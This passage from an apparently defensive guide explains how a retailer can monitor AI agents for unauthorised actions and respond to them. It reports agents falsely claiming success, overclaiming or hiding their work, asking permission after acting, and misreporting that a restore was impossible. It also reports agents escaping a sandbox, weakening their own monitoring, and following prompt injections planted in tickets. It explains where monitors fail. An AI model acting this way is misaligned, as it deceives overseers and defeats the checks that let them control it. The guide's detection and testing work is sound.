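| Fixed alerts | Yes, if the system logs refusals | If it is large or unusual | If it is large or unusual | Often |
| Reconciliation | No, because a refused call changes nothing | Yes, if the approved task is specific | Rarely | Yes |
| Comparison with normal behaviour | If refusals suddenly increase | If it changes the usual pattern | If it changes the usual pattern | If it changes the usual pattern |
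| Decoys | If the agent looks for extra access | Occasionally | If the attacker wants many records | If the intruder explores or copies in bulk |
| Transcript review | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the text also fools the reviewer | No, because there is no transcript |

### Five fixed alerts

A fixed alert sends somebody a message whenever a new log entry meets a set condition. Alerts are the cheapest method because many business platforms and log tools already offer them. The retailer starts with five alerts, whose thresholds and false-alarm rates are invented for illustration.

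| Alert | Condition | What it might reveal | Likely false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| New recipient domain | An agent's account emails a domain that is in neither the customer list nor the ticket history | An injected instruction to send order details to an outsider | One a month |
| Bulk reading or export | An agent's credential reads over 200 orders in an hour, or exports any customer records | Someone copying the customer database | Two a month, on busy days |
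| New lasting credential | Someone creates an API key, refresh token or connected app for an agent's account | An intruder preparing a way back in | One a month, from planned changes |
| Activity outside a task | An action appears under an agent's name when it has no open task, or comes from a server the retailer doesn't use | A copied key | Two a month, from late log entries |
| Repeated refusals | The order system or the policy check refuses three calls in one task | An agent looking for a way round a restriction | Five a week, mostly from customers asking about other people's orders |

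Together, these conditions would produce roughly one false alarm a day, which a small team can handle. The third condition covers only long-lived credentials, because the retailer's authorisation server issues short-lived tokens all day and an alert on every one would be useless.

The alert for new domains still works if a call gets round the rule that the support agent can reply only to the person who opened the ticket, because software checks the email platform's own log. Reads are harder to cover. If the order system doesn't log them, the retailer has to count them at the policy check, which misses any reads made directly with a stolen token.

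Before turning on an alert, staff should test it on the past month's logs. If a limit of 200 orders would have produced 40 alerts, it is too low.

Fixed alerts catch only actions that somebody anticipated. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical purchasing agent with broad access to a company's payments and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments through the agent. No alert goes off, and the audit logs look legitimate because a trusted agent performed every action.

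### Reconciling an email that has no task

Reconciliation means checking whether each action that an account log lists under an agent's name can be traced to a tool call, and that call to an approved task. This is mostly automatic once the logs share task identifiers.

Suppose that on the morning of Friday 27 November 2026, the retailer's software checks Thursday's email campaigns against the agent log. The email platform lists six campaigns sent by marketing-agent. Five have identifiers that match tasks in the log. Campaign 318 has no matching identifier, so an employee investigates.

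| Question | Where the employee looks | What the employee finds |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | The email platform's log | marketing-agent sent campaign 318 to 2,400 contacts at 02:17 |
| Did the agent request it? | The agent log, for the campaign number and for any sending call between 02:07 and 02:27 | No such call |
| Did a request reach the policy check? | The check's separate record | No decision about this campaign |
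| Had anyone approved it? | The marketing agent's approved tasks | Nothing for that night |
| Could the agent log have lost the call? | The records before and after 02:17 | The runtime recorded other agents' calls normally, and the chain of hashes is intact |
| Who connected? | The email platform's list of keys and network addresses | An unfamiliar address, using a key created on 21 May |

Someone other than the agent almost certainly used its key to make the call for campaign 318. The contractor is an obvious suspect because the key dates from the week they set up the agent, but a thief who found the key in an old settings file would leave the same evidence.

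The alert for activity outside a task would have detected the campaign within minutes if the email platform supplied its log continuously. Some platforms deliver entries hours late or only when a customer exports them. Reconciliation would then find the campaign the next morning, too late to stop it but in time to prevent another.

Most unmatched entries will have more ordinary explanations. An employee may have corrected a campaign while logged in as the agent, or the runtime may have crashed before saving a result. The retailer allows two hours for late entries to arrive, then has someone investigate any that remain unmatched and record the cause of each. If staff find thirty unmatched entries every morning and never fix the causes, they will soon stop reading the list.

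Besides matching each action to a task, the software has to compare the recipients, amounts and order numbers with those approved. If the agent sends the rucksack warning to all 80,000 contacts, the campaign matches a real task, but a manager approved only 1,900 recipients. The software can detect this only when the approval is specific. If the manager wrote only "send the strap warning", the software has no approved recipients to compare with the actual ones.

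An injected refund will usually pass, because a real ticket started the task and the agent really did make the call.

Reconciliation can also find actions that an agent claims to have taken but that no account log confirms. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined 9,876 runs of simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecom company, using models from eight frontier families. False claims of success made up 44% to 52% of all failures in the settings where only the agent could act on the system, compared with 3% in a setting where a simulated customer could check the result independently. The settings differed in other ways, so the independent check may not explain the whole difference.

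If the support agent tells a customer "your £60 is on its way" without issuing the refund, the customer will rely on that false claim, even though no unauthorised refund was made. Each night, the retailer can search the agent's replies for promised refunds and check that each one appears in the order system. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also recommend checking agents' reports against system logs.

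### Comparing an agent with its own past

A behavioural baseline describes what an agent normally does, such as how many refunds it issues in an hour. Software raises an alert when the agent departs from it by more than a set amount. The method can catch actions that nobody wrote a rule for, though someone has to choose what to measure and keep the baseline current.

The support agent issues about 60 refunds a day, or an average of five an hour if they fall within 12 hours. If refunds arrived independently at that rate, an hour with 12 or more would occur by chance about once every 15 days, and an hour with 15 or more about once a year. If an attacker added five refunds an hour, an alert set at 12 would take about three hours to go off on average, and one set at 15 would take about 12 hours. The retailer has to decide whether a warning nine hours earlier is worth two extra false alarms a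 month.

Real refunds don't arrive independently, because one faulty batch of zips can produce dozens in an afternoon. After Christmas, when the retailer handles 400 refunds a day, refunds would exceed either limit almost every hour. Refunds per ticket is a steadier measure because it rises less when the whole shop is busy. A new model or new instructions can also change the baseline, so the retailer needs to measure it again after each change and rely more on its other methods in the meantime.

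An agent's normal behaviour can include unauthorised actions. If the content agent had used its forgotten publishing connection every week, publishing would have been part of its baseline. An impostor who copies the agent's usual pace and hours is also hard to detect. The six agencies warn that detection models tuned to normal behaviour may miss an intruder who uses a trusted agent's identity.

*Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a paper on finding unapproved agents on employees' computers, concludes that authorisation depends on identity and policy, which behaviour alone can't establish. The researchers ran an agent and its "behavioural twin", an ordinary program that used the same script, command shell and pattern of connections but contacted a different remote service. A detector that ignored which service each one contacted had to flag both or neither.

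### Decoy records, credentials and tools

A decoy is something that no legitimate task uses, so any contact with it is suspicious. *PHANTOM* (2026), which proposes a way to tailor decoys to a particular organisation, credits Spitzner with distinguishing four kinds: fake user accounts, files, database records and credentials.

The retailer could add 80 invented customers to the 80,000 in its database, with believable names and orders and with email addresses at a domain it owns. No tickets will come from these customers, so the support agent has no reason to look them up, and the retailer could set an alert for any program that reads their records. The alert has to exclude the nightly backup and reports that count every order, because they also read these records.

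One customer in a thousand is then a decoy. If someone reads $k$ records at random, the chance of reading at least one decoy is approximately

$$P = 1 - 0.999^k$$

If one record in 1,000 is a decoy, an agent that reads 100 records at random has about a 10% chance of reading at least one decoy, and an agent that reads 1,000 has about a 63% chance. A full export is certain to include the decoys. Decoys therefore work well against bulk theft but hardly at all against an injected instruction to look up one neighbour's address.

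Decoy email addresses can also reveal a theft after the data has left. If a rival shop emails an invented customer, somebody has copied the list, even if the email platform never logged the read. The retailer's own campaigns will also reach these addresses, so the retailer looks only for mail from other senders.

Fake credentials work in a similar way. If the configuration file in the NordLayer case had contained a fake password, software that searched outgoing traffic for it could have exposed the leak in the first of the ten sessions. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) applies this method to agents that hold real credentials, and examines how to calibrate detection so that alarms are informative.

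A company can also give an agent fake tools. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) describes a prompt injection detector that watches five tools that do nothing, with names such as `admin_shell` and `system_key_dump`. The paper treats any call to one as a confirmed injection, with 100% precision. That is too confident, since Yang and colleagues found that models often switched to powerful tools because an ordinary one had failed, with no attacker involved. A call to `admin_shell` should still raise an alert, because the support agent shouldn't be running commands, but staff shouldn't assume that a customer's ticket caused it.

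There is little evidence on how much decoys add to other defences. According to *Optional Traps* (2026), few studies have compared a system that has decoys with an equally well-secured one that doesn't.

### Having a model read the transcripts

In transcript review, a second model reads the record of a task and judges whether the agent did anything it shouldn't have. This is the most expensive of the five methods to run, but the only one that can examine why an agent made a call. Unlike the judge that screens calls before they run, the reviewing model can read the whole record after the task ends, without delaying the customer.

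*Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) used such a reviewer in an experiment with agents working together in a team chat. The reviewer, GPT-5-nano, received the operator's instructions, the task, the action the operator had forbidden and some or all of the agent's history. Its prompt included a question about whether any action was unnecessary for the task and a warning that harmless actions sometimes look suspicious. The reviewer returned a score from 0 to 10.

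The retailer could write a similar prompt around its refund policy and send every task that scores 7 or more to a person. Its 67 million words of transcripts a day are roughly 90 million tokens. At an invented price of 10p per million tokens for a small model, reading them all would cost £9 a day, while a large model at £2 per million would cost £180. The retailer might use the small model for every task and the large one only for tasks the small model flags.

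OpenAI describes a monitor for long-running models that checks the full sequence of actions for signs that the agent is bypassing a restriction. Reading the whole task helps because actions that seem reasonable individually can look suspicious together. For example, five order lookups on one ticket might each be reasonable, but they look suspicious if all five follow a message that asks the agent to "check the other orders on this street".

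An agent's false account of its work can mislead a reviewer. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, agents described their work as complete whether or not their actions had succeeded, and model reviewers took this confidence as evidence of success. *The Agent Knew* (2026) cites earlier work in which agents concealed actions nobody had requested or claimed approvals they never had. It also found that prompts meant to improve agents' honesty can backfire, so asking an agent to report its own unauthorised actions is a poor substitute for checking. The retailer should give the reviewer the relevant account logs and approval records, and tell it to trust them over anything the agent wrote. The reviewer should have no tools, because it reads the same hostile tickets as the agent.

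Customers often notice a mistake before the software detects it. In a post on its alignment blog, OpenAI describes using models to find misbehaviour from users' reactions, even when the users don't realise anything has gone wrong. A customer who writes "I never asked for a refund" or "who is this order for?" gives the retailer a similar clue, so the reviewer should read the rest of the conversation, including messages that arrive after the agent's last action.

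Some misuse doesn't show in any single transcript. For example, the marketing agent might read support notes and use what customers wrote about illness to decide who gets an offer on loose-fitting coats. The finished list would look ordinary. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) proves that a monitor which examines one run at a time can't detect this sort of dependence on restricted data without raising false alarms. Staff would have to rerun the task without the notes and see whether the list changed. It is safer to prevent this by building the list only from permitted data, even if the offer then reaches less suitable customers.

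### Why rare events swamp reviewers

A monitor can be accurate and still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that four of the retailer's 20,000 daily calls are unauthorised, and that a monitor catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It will flag 3.6 unauthorised calls on an average day, along with 200 legitimate ones. The precision, meaning the share of alerts that turn out to be real, is

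$$\frac{4 \times 0.9}{4 \times 0.9 + 19{,}996 \times 0.01} = \frac{3.6}{203.6} \approx 1.8\%$$

Reviewing the alerts at five minutes each would take someone 17 hours a day to find three or four bad calls. People would start dismissing alerts unread. To reach 50% precision with this monitor alone, the retailer would have to cut false alarms from one call in 100 to about one in 5,500.

Adding a second stage is usually easier. Suppose a second monitor checks only the calls that the first one flagged, catching 90% of the unauthorised ones and wrongly flagging 2% of the legitimate ones.

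| | After one stage | After two stages |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised calls flagged per day | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| Legitimate calls flagged per day | 200 | 4 |
| Total alerts | 204 | 7 |
| Precision | 1.8% | 45% |
| Share of unauthorised calls caught | 90% | 81% |
| Review time at five minutes each | 17 hours | 36 minutes |

The extra stage makes the work manageable, but the retailer now misses about five unauthorised calls a week instead of three.

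These figures assume that the two stages make independent errors. Their errors probably won't be independent if the same model reads the same transcript twice, since whatever confused it the first time may confuse it again. If the second stage passed on 20% of the false alarms instead of 2%, there would be 40 a day, and precision would fall to about 7%. The stages should therefore use different evidence. For example, a small model could read the transcript first, and the second stage could compare the call with the account log and the approved task.

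Precision also depends on how common unauthorised calls are, which nobody knows. If there were one every five days, the precision of the same two stages would be about 4%; if there were twenty a day, it would be about 80%. The retailer therefore can't judge how good its monitor is from precision alone.

Serious alerts can be rare. *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks* (Ellis, 2026) reported that an earlier OpenAI monitor had reviewed tens of millions of coding sessions in five months. About 1,000 sessions, fewer than one in 10,000, raised an alert of moderate severity, and many of those came from deliberate tests. None raised the most serious kind. These figures leave out anything the monitor missed, and a coding session isn't comparable to a single tool call.

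The retailer can also reduce false alarms by monitoring fewer calls. If 3,000 of the 20,000 calls send a message, pay a refund or change a record, a monitor restricted to those would raise about 30 false alarms instead of 200. The retailer would then depend on its other methods to detect data theft.

### OpenAI's layered monitoring

OpenAI published an account of its internal monitoring on 29 October 2026, in OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). The system uses cheap checks to select cases for more expensive ones, as the two-stage example does, but with four layers. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes how they work:

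- Layer 0 uses activation probes, small classifiers that look for worrying patterns in the model's internal activity. OpenAI sets them to catch as much as possible and accepts the false alarms. A random 5% of the activity they pass also goes to the next layer.
- Layer 1 is a model that reviews the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool calls, looking for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate tests.
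- Layer 2 is an investigating agent that can read the full history and run code in an isolated environment to examine the evidence. Separate investigators look for security incidents and for behaviour that merits research.
- Layer 3, for sensitive work, compares the transcripts with network logs and other evidence from outside the conversation, then decides whether to alert a person.

OpenAI sends its most advanced training runs and all internal use of Codex, its coding agent, straight to Layer 1 without first using the probes. The reviewer checks them at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to save space. OpenAI is moving towards a maximum of 30 minutes between checks, because an agent can do a lot in one long turn.

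For models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI monitors every reinforcement learning run (training in which the model earns rewards for good results), every evaluation and every environment in which the model has tools. Diario TI's Spanish-language news report *OpenAI* adds that the monitoring covers most work by models that OpenAI considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), OpenAI says it monitors its frontier models in most internal and external settings, including all internal settings that use tools.

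OpenAI gives two examples of the system's speed. In September, a model in training reached the internet from an environment that was supposed to be isolated. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* attributes this to misconfigured DNS, the service that translates site names into network addresses. The monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI then paused frontier reinforcement learning while it strengthened the isolation.

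The other example is a replay of the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had not been running the new monitors on the evaluations concerned. With the monitors running on the recorded behaviour, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face's systems.

The September case is better evidence, because the monitors had to find something OpenAI didn't yet know about. OpenAI had expanded the system in response to the Hugging Face incident, so it would be surprising if the system had missed a replay of it. Diario TI notes that nobody outside OpenAI has published a validation of the replay, and that OpenAI's post gives no detection rates. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, also found gaps in the version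 of the monitoring OpenAI used in July.

False alarms limit how widely even OpenAI can use urgent alerts. Top-priority alerts usually reach its staff within 15 minutes, but only those from frontier training can reach them at any hour. Alerts from most other work reach staff only during office hours, and OpenAI has turned off urgent alerts for its internal use of Codex. The company is working on a safeguard that would pause an activity if nobody dismissed a critical alert within 30 minutes.

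### What an ordinary company can copy

The retailer can build simple versions of Layers 1 to 3 from what it already has. A small model can read each transcript, a larger one can investigate the tasks the first flags, and software can check the results against the account logs before alerting anyone. The retailer can also adopt the checks at fixed intervals, which would be most useful for the content agent because it might work on an article for hours, while most support tasks last a few minutes.

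The retailer can't use activation probes on a model it accesses through a supplier's programming interface, because the supplier doesn't give customers the model's internal activity. *The Agent Knew* reports that this activity can be used to forecast an unauthorised action and help to stop it, with the threshold set so that only a fixed share of harmless actions is blocked. A company running an open-weight model on its own servers could try this, but it would need specialists whom a clothing retailer is unlikely to employ. Some suppliers also withhold the model's full reasoning or provide only a summary, so the retailer's reviewer may have less to read than OpenAI's.

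The retailer could easily copy the random 5% sample but would learn little from it. If the retailer's first monitor misses 0.4 unauthorised calls a day, a 5% sample of the unflagged calls would include a missed one about once every 50 days. Inserting test cases would show much sooner how well the monitor detects unauthorised calls.

A company can get some of this protection from its supplier. OpenAI runs an adapted version of its monitoring on selected outside use of its most capable models. NDTV Profit reports that the monitoring can pause a conversation where the product supports this, and that business customers can have alerts sent automatically to their own security teams. OpenAI's staff don't routinely review these cases. Diario TI adds that the monitoring covers requests with tools through the company's Responses API but not its Chat Completions API, so the retailer should ask which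 API its runtime uses.

OpenAI also doesn't reduce a model's reward when a training sample sets off a monitor, because the model may learn to hide misconduct by leaving it out of its reasoning. The retailer doesn't train models, but rewording its agent's instructions could have a similar effect. If Maya Osei keeps rewording the support agent's prompt until a certain alert stops, she should check in the order system whether the agent has stopped issuing the refunds or merely describes them differently.

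### How far routine monitoring can be trusted

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 incidents in which AI agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. The collection began with METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. Of the 44 incidents, 25 combine overreach with some deception, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review. But no agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring "could catch all of them if applied".

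This is encouraging for a company that keeps good logs, but METR was judging what monitoring could have done and didn't run a monitor on the incidents. The collection also includes only cases that somebody had already noticed. They came from METR's own tests (18 incidents), public documents (24) and reports that companies shared anonymously (2), so the collection could not include an action that left no visible trace. METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or didn't report.

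Later evidence weakens the conclusion further. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) describes two cases, disclosed in October, in which OpenAI's agents weakened the monitoring itself. A company can no longer assume its monitor will be running when needed, which is another reason for the weekly test alert.

Detection may also come too late. A monitor that read transcripts at the end of each turn would have reported the nine-second deletion at PocketOS accurately, but only after the data had gone. Detection works better for harm that builds up over time, such as a series of small refunds or a slow theft of records. For actions that do all their damage at once, the retailer has to withhold the permission or check the call before it runs.

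Nobody seems to have published measurements of how often monitors catch unauthorised actions in real office, support or marketing work. Researchers have run tests in simulated offices, and Anthropic's miss rates for auto mode come from coding. The customer-service results in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* are closer to the retailer's work, but they come from a simulation and concern false claims of success rather than unauthorised actions. The *Technical primer* from Britain's AI Security Institute (2 December 2026) says that many monitoring techniques are new, that their limits are poorly understood and that some of the most useful ones could become less effective as AI develops. OpenAI has already said that Astra and other advanced models have gained more control over what their written reasoning reveals.

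The retailer therefore has to measure its own monitor's detection rate. Staff could write 50 test tasks that include wrong refunds, hidden instructions and oversized campaigns, run them in the test system and pass the logs to the monitor. If the monitor caught 45, the true rate for cases like these would probably lie between 78% and 97%. Someone who didn't build the monitor should write the tests, and should add new ones whenever the monitor misses a real incident.

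## Responding to an unauthorised action and revising the agent's access

When an alert turns out to be real, staff have to limit the damage before they investigate the cause. The retailer writes down the order of work in advance:

1. Stop new calls by setting the policy check to block everything from the agent.
2. Revoke the agent's tokens and keys at each business system.
3. Halt whatever the agent has already set going, including queued messages, scheduled posts and sub-agents.
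4. Copy the logs, the transcript and any notes the agent kept.
5. Find every account, customer and record affected.
6. Undo what can be undone.
7. Tell the people affected, and the regulator if the law requires it.

The first step only requires flipping one switch, but it doesn't stop an impostor whose calls bypass the check, so staff also need the second step. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, recommends a similar order and also recommends blocking the agent's outgoing traffic. *AI Investigations*, an unsigned checklist from June 2026, advises suspending the agent's process instead of ending it, because ending it can erase the contents of its memory. The retailer would lose little either way, because its runtime saves transcripts while the agent runs.

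*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) warns that a repair can erase evidence, so the company should copy the evidence first. For example, if an employee deletes a ticket that contains a hidden instruction before anyone copies it, nobody can search other tickets for the same text.

The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre suggests switching an agent to read-only tools as one way to contain it. This could work for a support agent that has issued a wrong refund, but not for one that may be leaking data. Staff also shouldn't ask the agent to fix its own mistake. An engineer quoted by TechTarget warns that an agent can make one wrong decision and then make things worse by acting on it.

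### What keeps running after the model stops

The agent has often finished its part of an action before anyone notices a problem. If the marketing agent schedules a campaign for 18:00, the email platform will send it even if the agent has been off since noon.

| What the agent left behind | Where it runs | How staff stop it |
|---|---|---|
| A scheduled campaign or post | The email platform or scheduling tool | Pause it there |
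| A workflow, such as a reminder to everyone who clicks a link | The email platform | Turn off the workflow |
| A token issued earlier | Any system that accepts it | Revoke it, and disable the agent's account in systems that don't check for revocation |
| A sub-agent | The runtime, as a separate task | Search the agent log for linked tasks and stop each one |
| Notes that other agents read | The help desk or a shared store | Copy them, then move them out of the other agents' reach |

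The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that operators can't always see the sub-agents an agent starts, so staff should search for them even if they don't expect any.

An agent's notes can spread its mistakes to other agents. In an experiment in *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026), a memory system kept returning a withdrawn policy, and in 62 runs an agent acted unsafely and wrote its decision in a journal. A second agent, asked an ordinary question, repeated the decision in 42 of those runs. Filtering what the second agent read cut this to 13.

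Restarting an agent can cause it to repeat earlier actions. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) demonstrated an attack on LangGraph, a framework for building agents, in which restoring an agent from a saved state led to a duplicate payment. Before restarting a task, staff should check the account log to see which steps the agent has already taken.

### A discount code sent to the wrong list

In this invented case, Ines Falk asks the marketing agent to email an apology and a £15 discount code to the 1,200 customers whose November parcels arrived late. The agent picks an older list with a similar name, which contains all 12,000 customers who have had a late parcel since 2022. Every campaign is held for an hour before it is sent, but Falk checks only the wording, not the number of recipients. At 10:00 on Wednesday 2 December the platform emails the first 500 people, and it will email the other 11,500 at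 10:30.

| Time | What staff do | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| **First 5 minutes** | | |
| 10:12 | A customer asks why the shop is apologising, since she last ordered in 2023. Maya Osei notes the time and pauses the campaign | Osei |
| 10:14 | Osei blocks the agent at the policy check and disables its key to the email platform | Osei |
| 10:16 | Osei phones Falk | Osei |
| **First hour** | | |
| 10:25 | Falk cancels a reminder that the agent had scheduled for 18:00 and turns off a follow-up to anyone who clicks the code | Falk |
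| 10:35 | The IT employee stops a sub-agent that is still drafting reminders, then copies the logs and transcript | IT employee |
| 10:50 | The finance manager lets the 500 recipients use the code once each and blocks it for everyone else | Finance manager |
| 11:05 | Falk compares the lists and finds that 52 of the 500 recipients were meant to get the code | Falk |
| **First day** | | |
| 14:00 | Falk and the IT employee establish the cause | Falk |
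| 15:00 | Falk emails the other 448 recipients to explain the mistake, and sends the code to the 1,148 customers still waiting for it | Falk |
| 16:00 | The finance manager, who also handles data protection, records whether the law requires notice | Finance manager |
| 17:00 | The agent gets back permission to draft campaigns, but not to send them | Falk and the finance manager |

Osei doesn't need Falk's permission to stop the agent, because a needless stop would only delay a newsletter. Restarting the agent is riskier, so its owner decides whether to do that.

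The half-hour pause after the first 500 emails saved the retailer the most money. The 448 mistaken codes could cost up to £6,720. If the whole campaign had gone out, there would have been 10,800 mistaken codes, which could have cost up to £162,000.

Staff can't recall the 500 delivered emails or stop people from sharing screenshots. They could cancel orders that used the discount code, but annoying those customers would probably do more harm than honouring it.

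*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends deciding before launch whether the effects of each kind of action are reversible, compensable, pausable or irreversible. A waiting campaign can be paused and a wrong charge can be compensated with a refund, but disclosing an address is irreversible. The paper recommends judging this by an action's consequences, not only by whether someone can reverse the command.

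Staff should test whether they can restore what an agent has damaged before treating it as lost. In July 2025 an agent from the coding service Replit damaged the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin's live database. According to an account in the AI Incident Database, the agent told Lemkin that restoring an earlier version was impossible, but the restoration worked.

Staff looking for affected accounts should also check for unauthorised activity before the first known event. TechTarget reports that in July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its models had entered other organisations' live systems, one of which had gone unnoticed for months.

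### Finding the cause

Each of the four kinds of unauthorised action needs a different repair, so staff first work out which kind occurred. They can usually do this by asking the following questions in order until an answer identifies the kind.

| Question | If so, it was | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Is the call missing from an otherwise complete agent log? | An impostor call | Replace the key, find out how it leaked and check everything done with it since its creation |
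| Did the agent attempt something outside the access the retailer gave it? | An out-of-scope call | If the system refused, find out why the agent tried. If the call succeeded, remove the extra credential or close the gap it used |
| Did text from an outsider ask for the action? | An injected call | Quarantine the text, search for copies and narrow what the agent can do after reading such material |
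| Did the action differ from what the responsible person approved? | An off-task call | Make the approval more specific, add a limit or correct the tool |

A company that misdiagnoses an unauthorised action can leave the problem in place, for example by rewriting the agent's instructions when a contractor has its key, or by replacing the key when the agent itself chose the wrong list.

The last question applies to Falk's case because the agent log contains the call, the agent was allowed to use both lists, and no outsider had written anything it read.

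The retailer still has to find out why the agent chose the older list. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes three kinds of factors to look for: the system's design, the context in which the agent worked, and errors in how it handled the task. The retailer's instructions never told the agent to ask when two lists matched a request. The tool returned the lists' names without their sizes or dates. The agent treated the ambiguous request as clear.

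To address each factor, the retailer adds the instruction, makes the tool show sizes and dates, and has the policy check reject any campaign whose list or number of recipients differs from the approved one. The change to the policy check is the most dependable because it still works if the agent misreads the request.

Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping the exact versions of the model and tools, with a log of changes to them, so that investigators can reconstruct an incident. A rerun that goes well doesn't rule out a suspected cause, because the agent may act differently each time. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes AI incident analysis as still at an early stage, so the retailer shouldn't expect an established method to settle hard cases.

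### Why the agent's own account isn't enough

When investigators ask an agent what it did, its answer is likely to leave out a lot. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared coding agents' final reports with logs of their actions in 5,851 real sessions. The reports mentioned about one action in eleven. The further an agent departed from its stated plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan rather than its actions. An agent's report may therefore be least useful when something has gone wrong.

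An agent's report of its own work can be false. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to review sets of files and checked which files they had opened. In 67.9% of runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, it either claimed a complete review or didn't disclose the gap. Nobody had pressured the agents or told them to lie.

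*The Agent Knew* describes simulated tasks in which some agents took a forbidden action and then asked permission for it as though they hadn't yet acted. When the approver refused, the agents reported that they had been unable to proceed, which could mislead an investigator. Across 1,081 violations, 70% of reports were false when the agent had asked permission after acting, compared with 8% otherwise. Giving agents the true activity log before they reported lowered the rate of such false reports only slightly, from 80% to 71%.

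If Falk sees a refused request in the approval queue, she should compare the time of the request with the email platform's log, because the refusal alone doesn't show that the campaign never went out.

These studies mostly cover coding agents or simulations, so the rates may not apply to a marketing agent. But checking an account log takes a few minutes, so staff have little reason to accept the agent's word instead. AI Investigations advises against asking the agent for an explanation early on, because its answer can contaminate the record and people's memories. Staff can ask later, in a copy of the session, and treat the answer as a lead to check.

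### Who must be told and by when

In Britain, the main duty concerns personal data breaches. The official business guidance *UK General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR)* defines these as security incidents, deliberate or accidental, that affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of personal data. The required response depends on the risk to people, according to *What is an accidental personal information breach?* from the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator.

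| Risk to the people affected | What the company must do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Unlikely | Record the breach, its effects and the remedy | None stated |
| Likely | Also report it to the regulator | Without undue delay and, where possible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of it |
| High | Also tell the people affected | Without undue delay |

The discount emails probably don't count as a breach, since each recipient saw only their own name and a general code. The finance manager should still record the reasons for this conclusion. If some recipients had opted out of marketing, the emails may still have broken the separate rules on marketing messages.

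If the agent had instead put another customer's name, address and order in each email, the retailer would have to assess the risk quickly. Weekends count towards the deadline, so it would have until 10:12 on Saturday to report, counting from Osei's note at 10:12 on Wednesday. It wouldn't need to finish investigating first, because the ICO's *UK GDPR data breach reporting (DPA 2018)* encourages companies to "report early" and "update later".

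The EU's version of the rule also has a 72-hour deadline, and could apply if the emails reached customers in Dublin. Article 33, reproduced in GDPR.eu's *General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR)*, requires a late report to include reasons for the delay. It also requires a supplier that processes the data to tell the retailer about a breach without undue delay. The retailer's contracts with suppliers should name a contact and set a deadline in hours for reporting breaches, because a slow supplier leaves the retailer less time to protect customers.

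The EU's 72-hour deadline may change. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) explains that on 21 October the Council of the EU backed extending it to 96 hours and requiring reports only of breaches likely to pose a high risk. This is a negotiating position. According to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026), talks can't begin until the European Parliament adopts its own position. Until a new law takes effect, the retailer should work to 72 hours.

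The same incident can trigger other reporting duties. Thomas Helbing's *Personal Data Breach (Data Breach)* notes that a GDPR report doesn't replace the security notices that the EU's NIS 2 Directive requires from some essential and important organisations. US states have their own breach laws, with different deadlines and definitions of personal data. Contracts with insurers and payment providers may set shorter deadlines than any of these laws.

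The retailer should tell customers about mistakes that affect them, even where no law requires notice. Its message should give a reference number for the action and a person to contact. *When Agents Act Unwatched* points out that a customer shouldn't need access to an employee's agent console to get a record corrected.

### Rehearsing before launch

The Cloud Security Alliance says that very few security teams have a documented response to an incident such as a prompt injection that has been working for three weeks. The retailer can find many of the gaps in its own plan by rehearsing it in its test system with test accounts and invented customers.

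One exercise uses 40 sample tickets, ten of which contain planted instructions to refund another customer's order, reveal an address or write an internal note for the other agents. The instructions appear in white text, photographs or quoted emails. Staff record whether the agent obeyed, whether the policy check blocked the call and whether the monitor raised an alert. If the agent ignores all ten, the policy check hasn't been tested, so staff should also send the harmful calls to it directly.

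The other exercise is a timed revocation drill. Without warning, a colleague tells the person on duty that an agent's key has leaked. A tester sends a harmless call to each system every ten seconds with the agent's existing credentials and records when each system starts refusing. The retailer's first drill might produce these invented results:

| What staff had to stop | Time taken | Reason for any delay |
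|---|---|---|
| Calls through the policy check | 40 seconds | None |
| The email platform's key | 3 minutes | Osei had to find the right settings page |
| Tokens for the order system | 7 minutes | The system accepted an existing token until it expired |
| A scheduled test campaign | Not stopped | The plan didn't mention scheduled campaigns |

The retailer adds scheduled campaigns to the plan, saves a link to the settings page and finds out how to disable the agent's account in the order system. It then repeats the drill on a Sunday evening with Falk unavailable, because incidents can happen outside office hours. Staff should also practise restoring a database from its backup. After a real incident, staff add the incident to the tests, as *SoK* recommends.

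### Widening access in stages

The support agent starts by proposing replies and refunds for staff to approve. The company needs to set the conditions for moving to each later stage in advance. Otherwise, a busy manager may widen access just because nothing has gone wrong lately.

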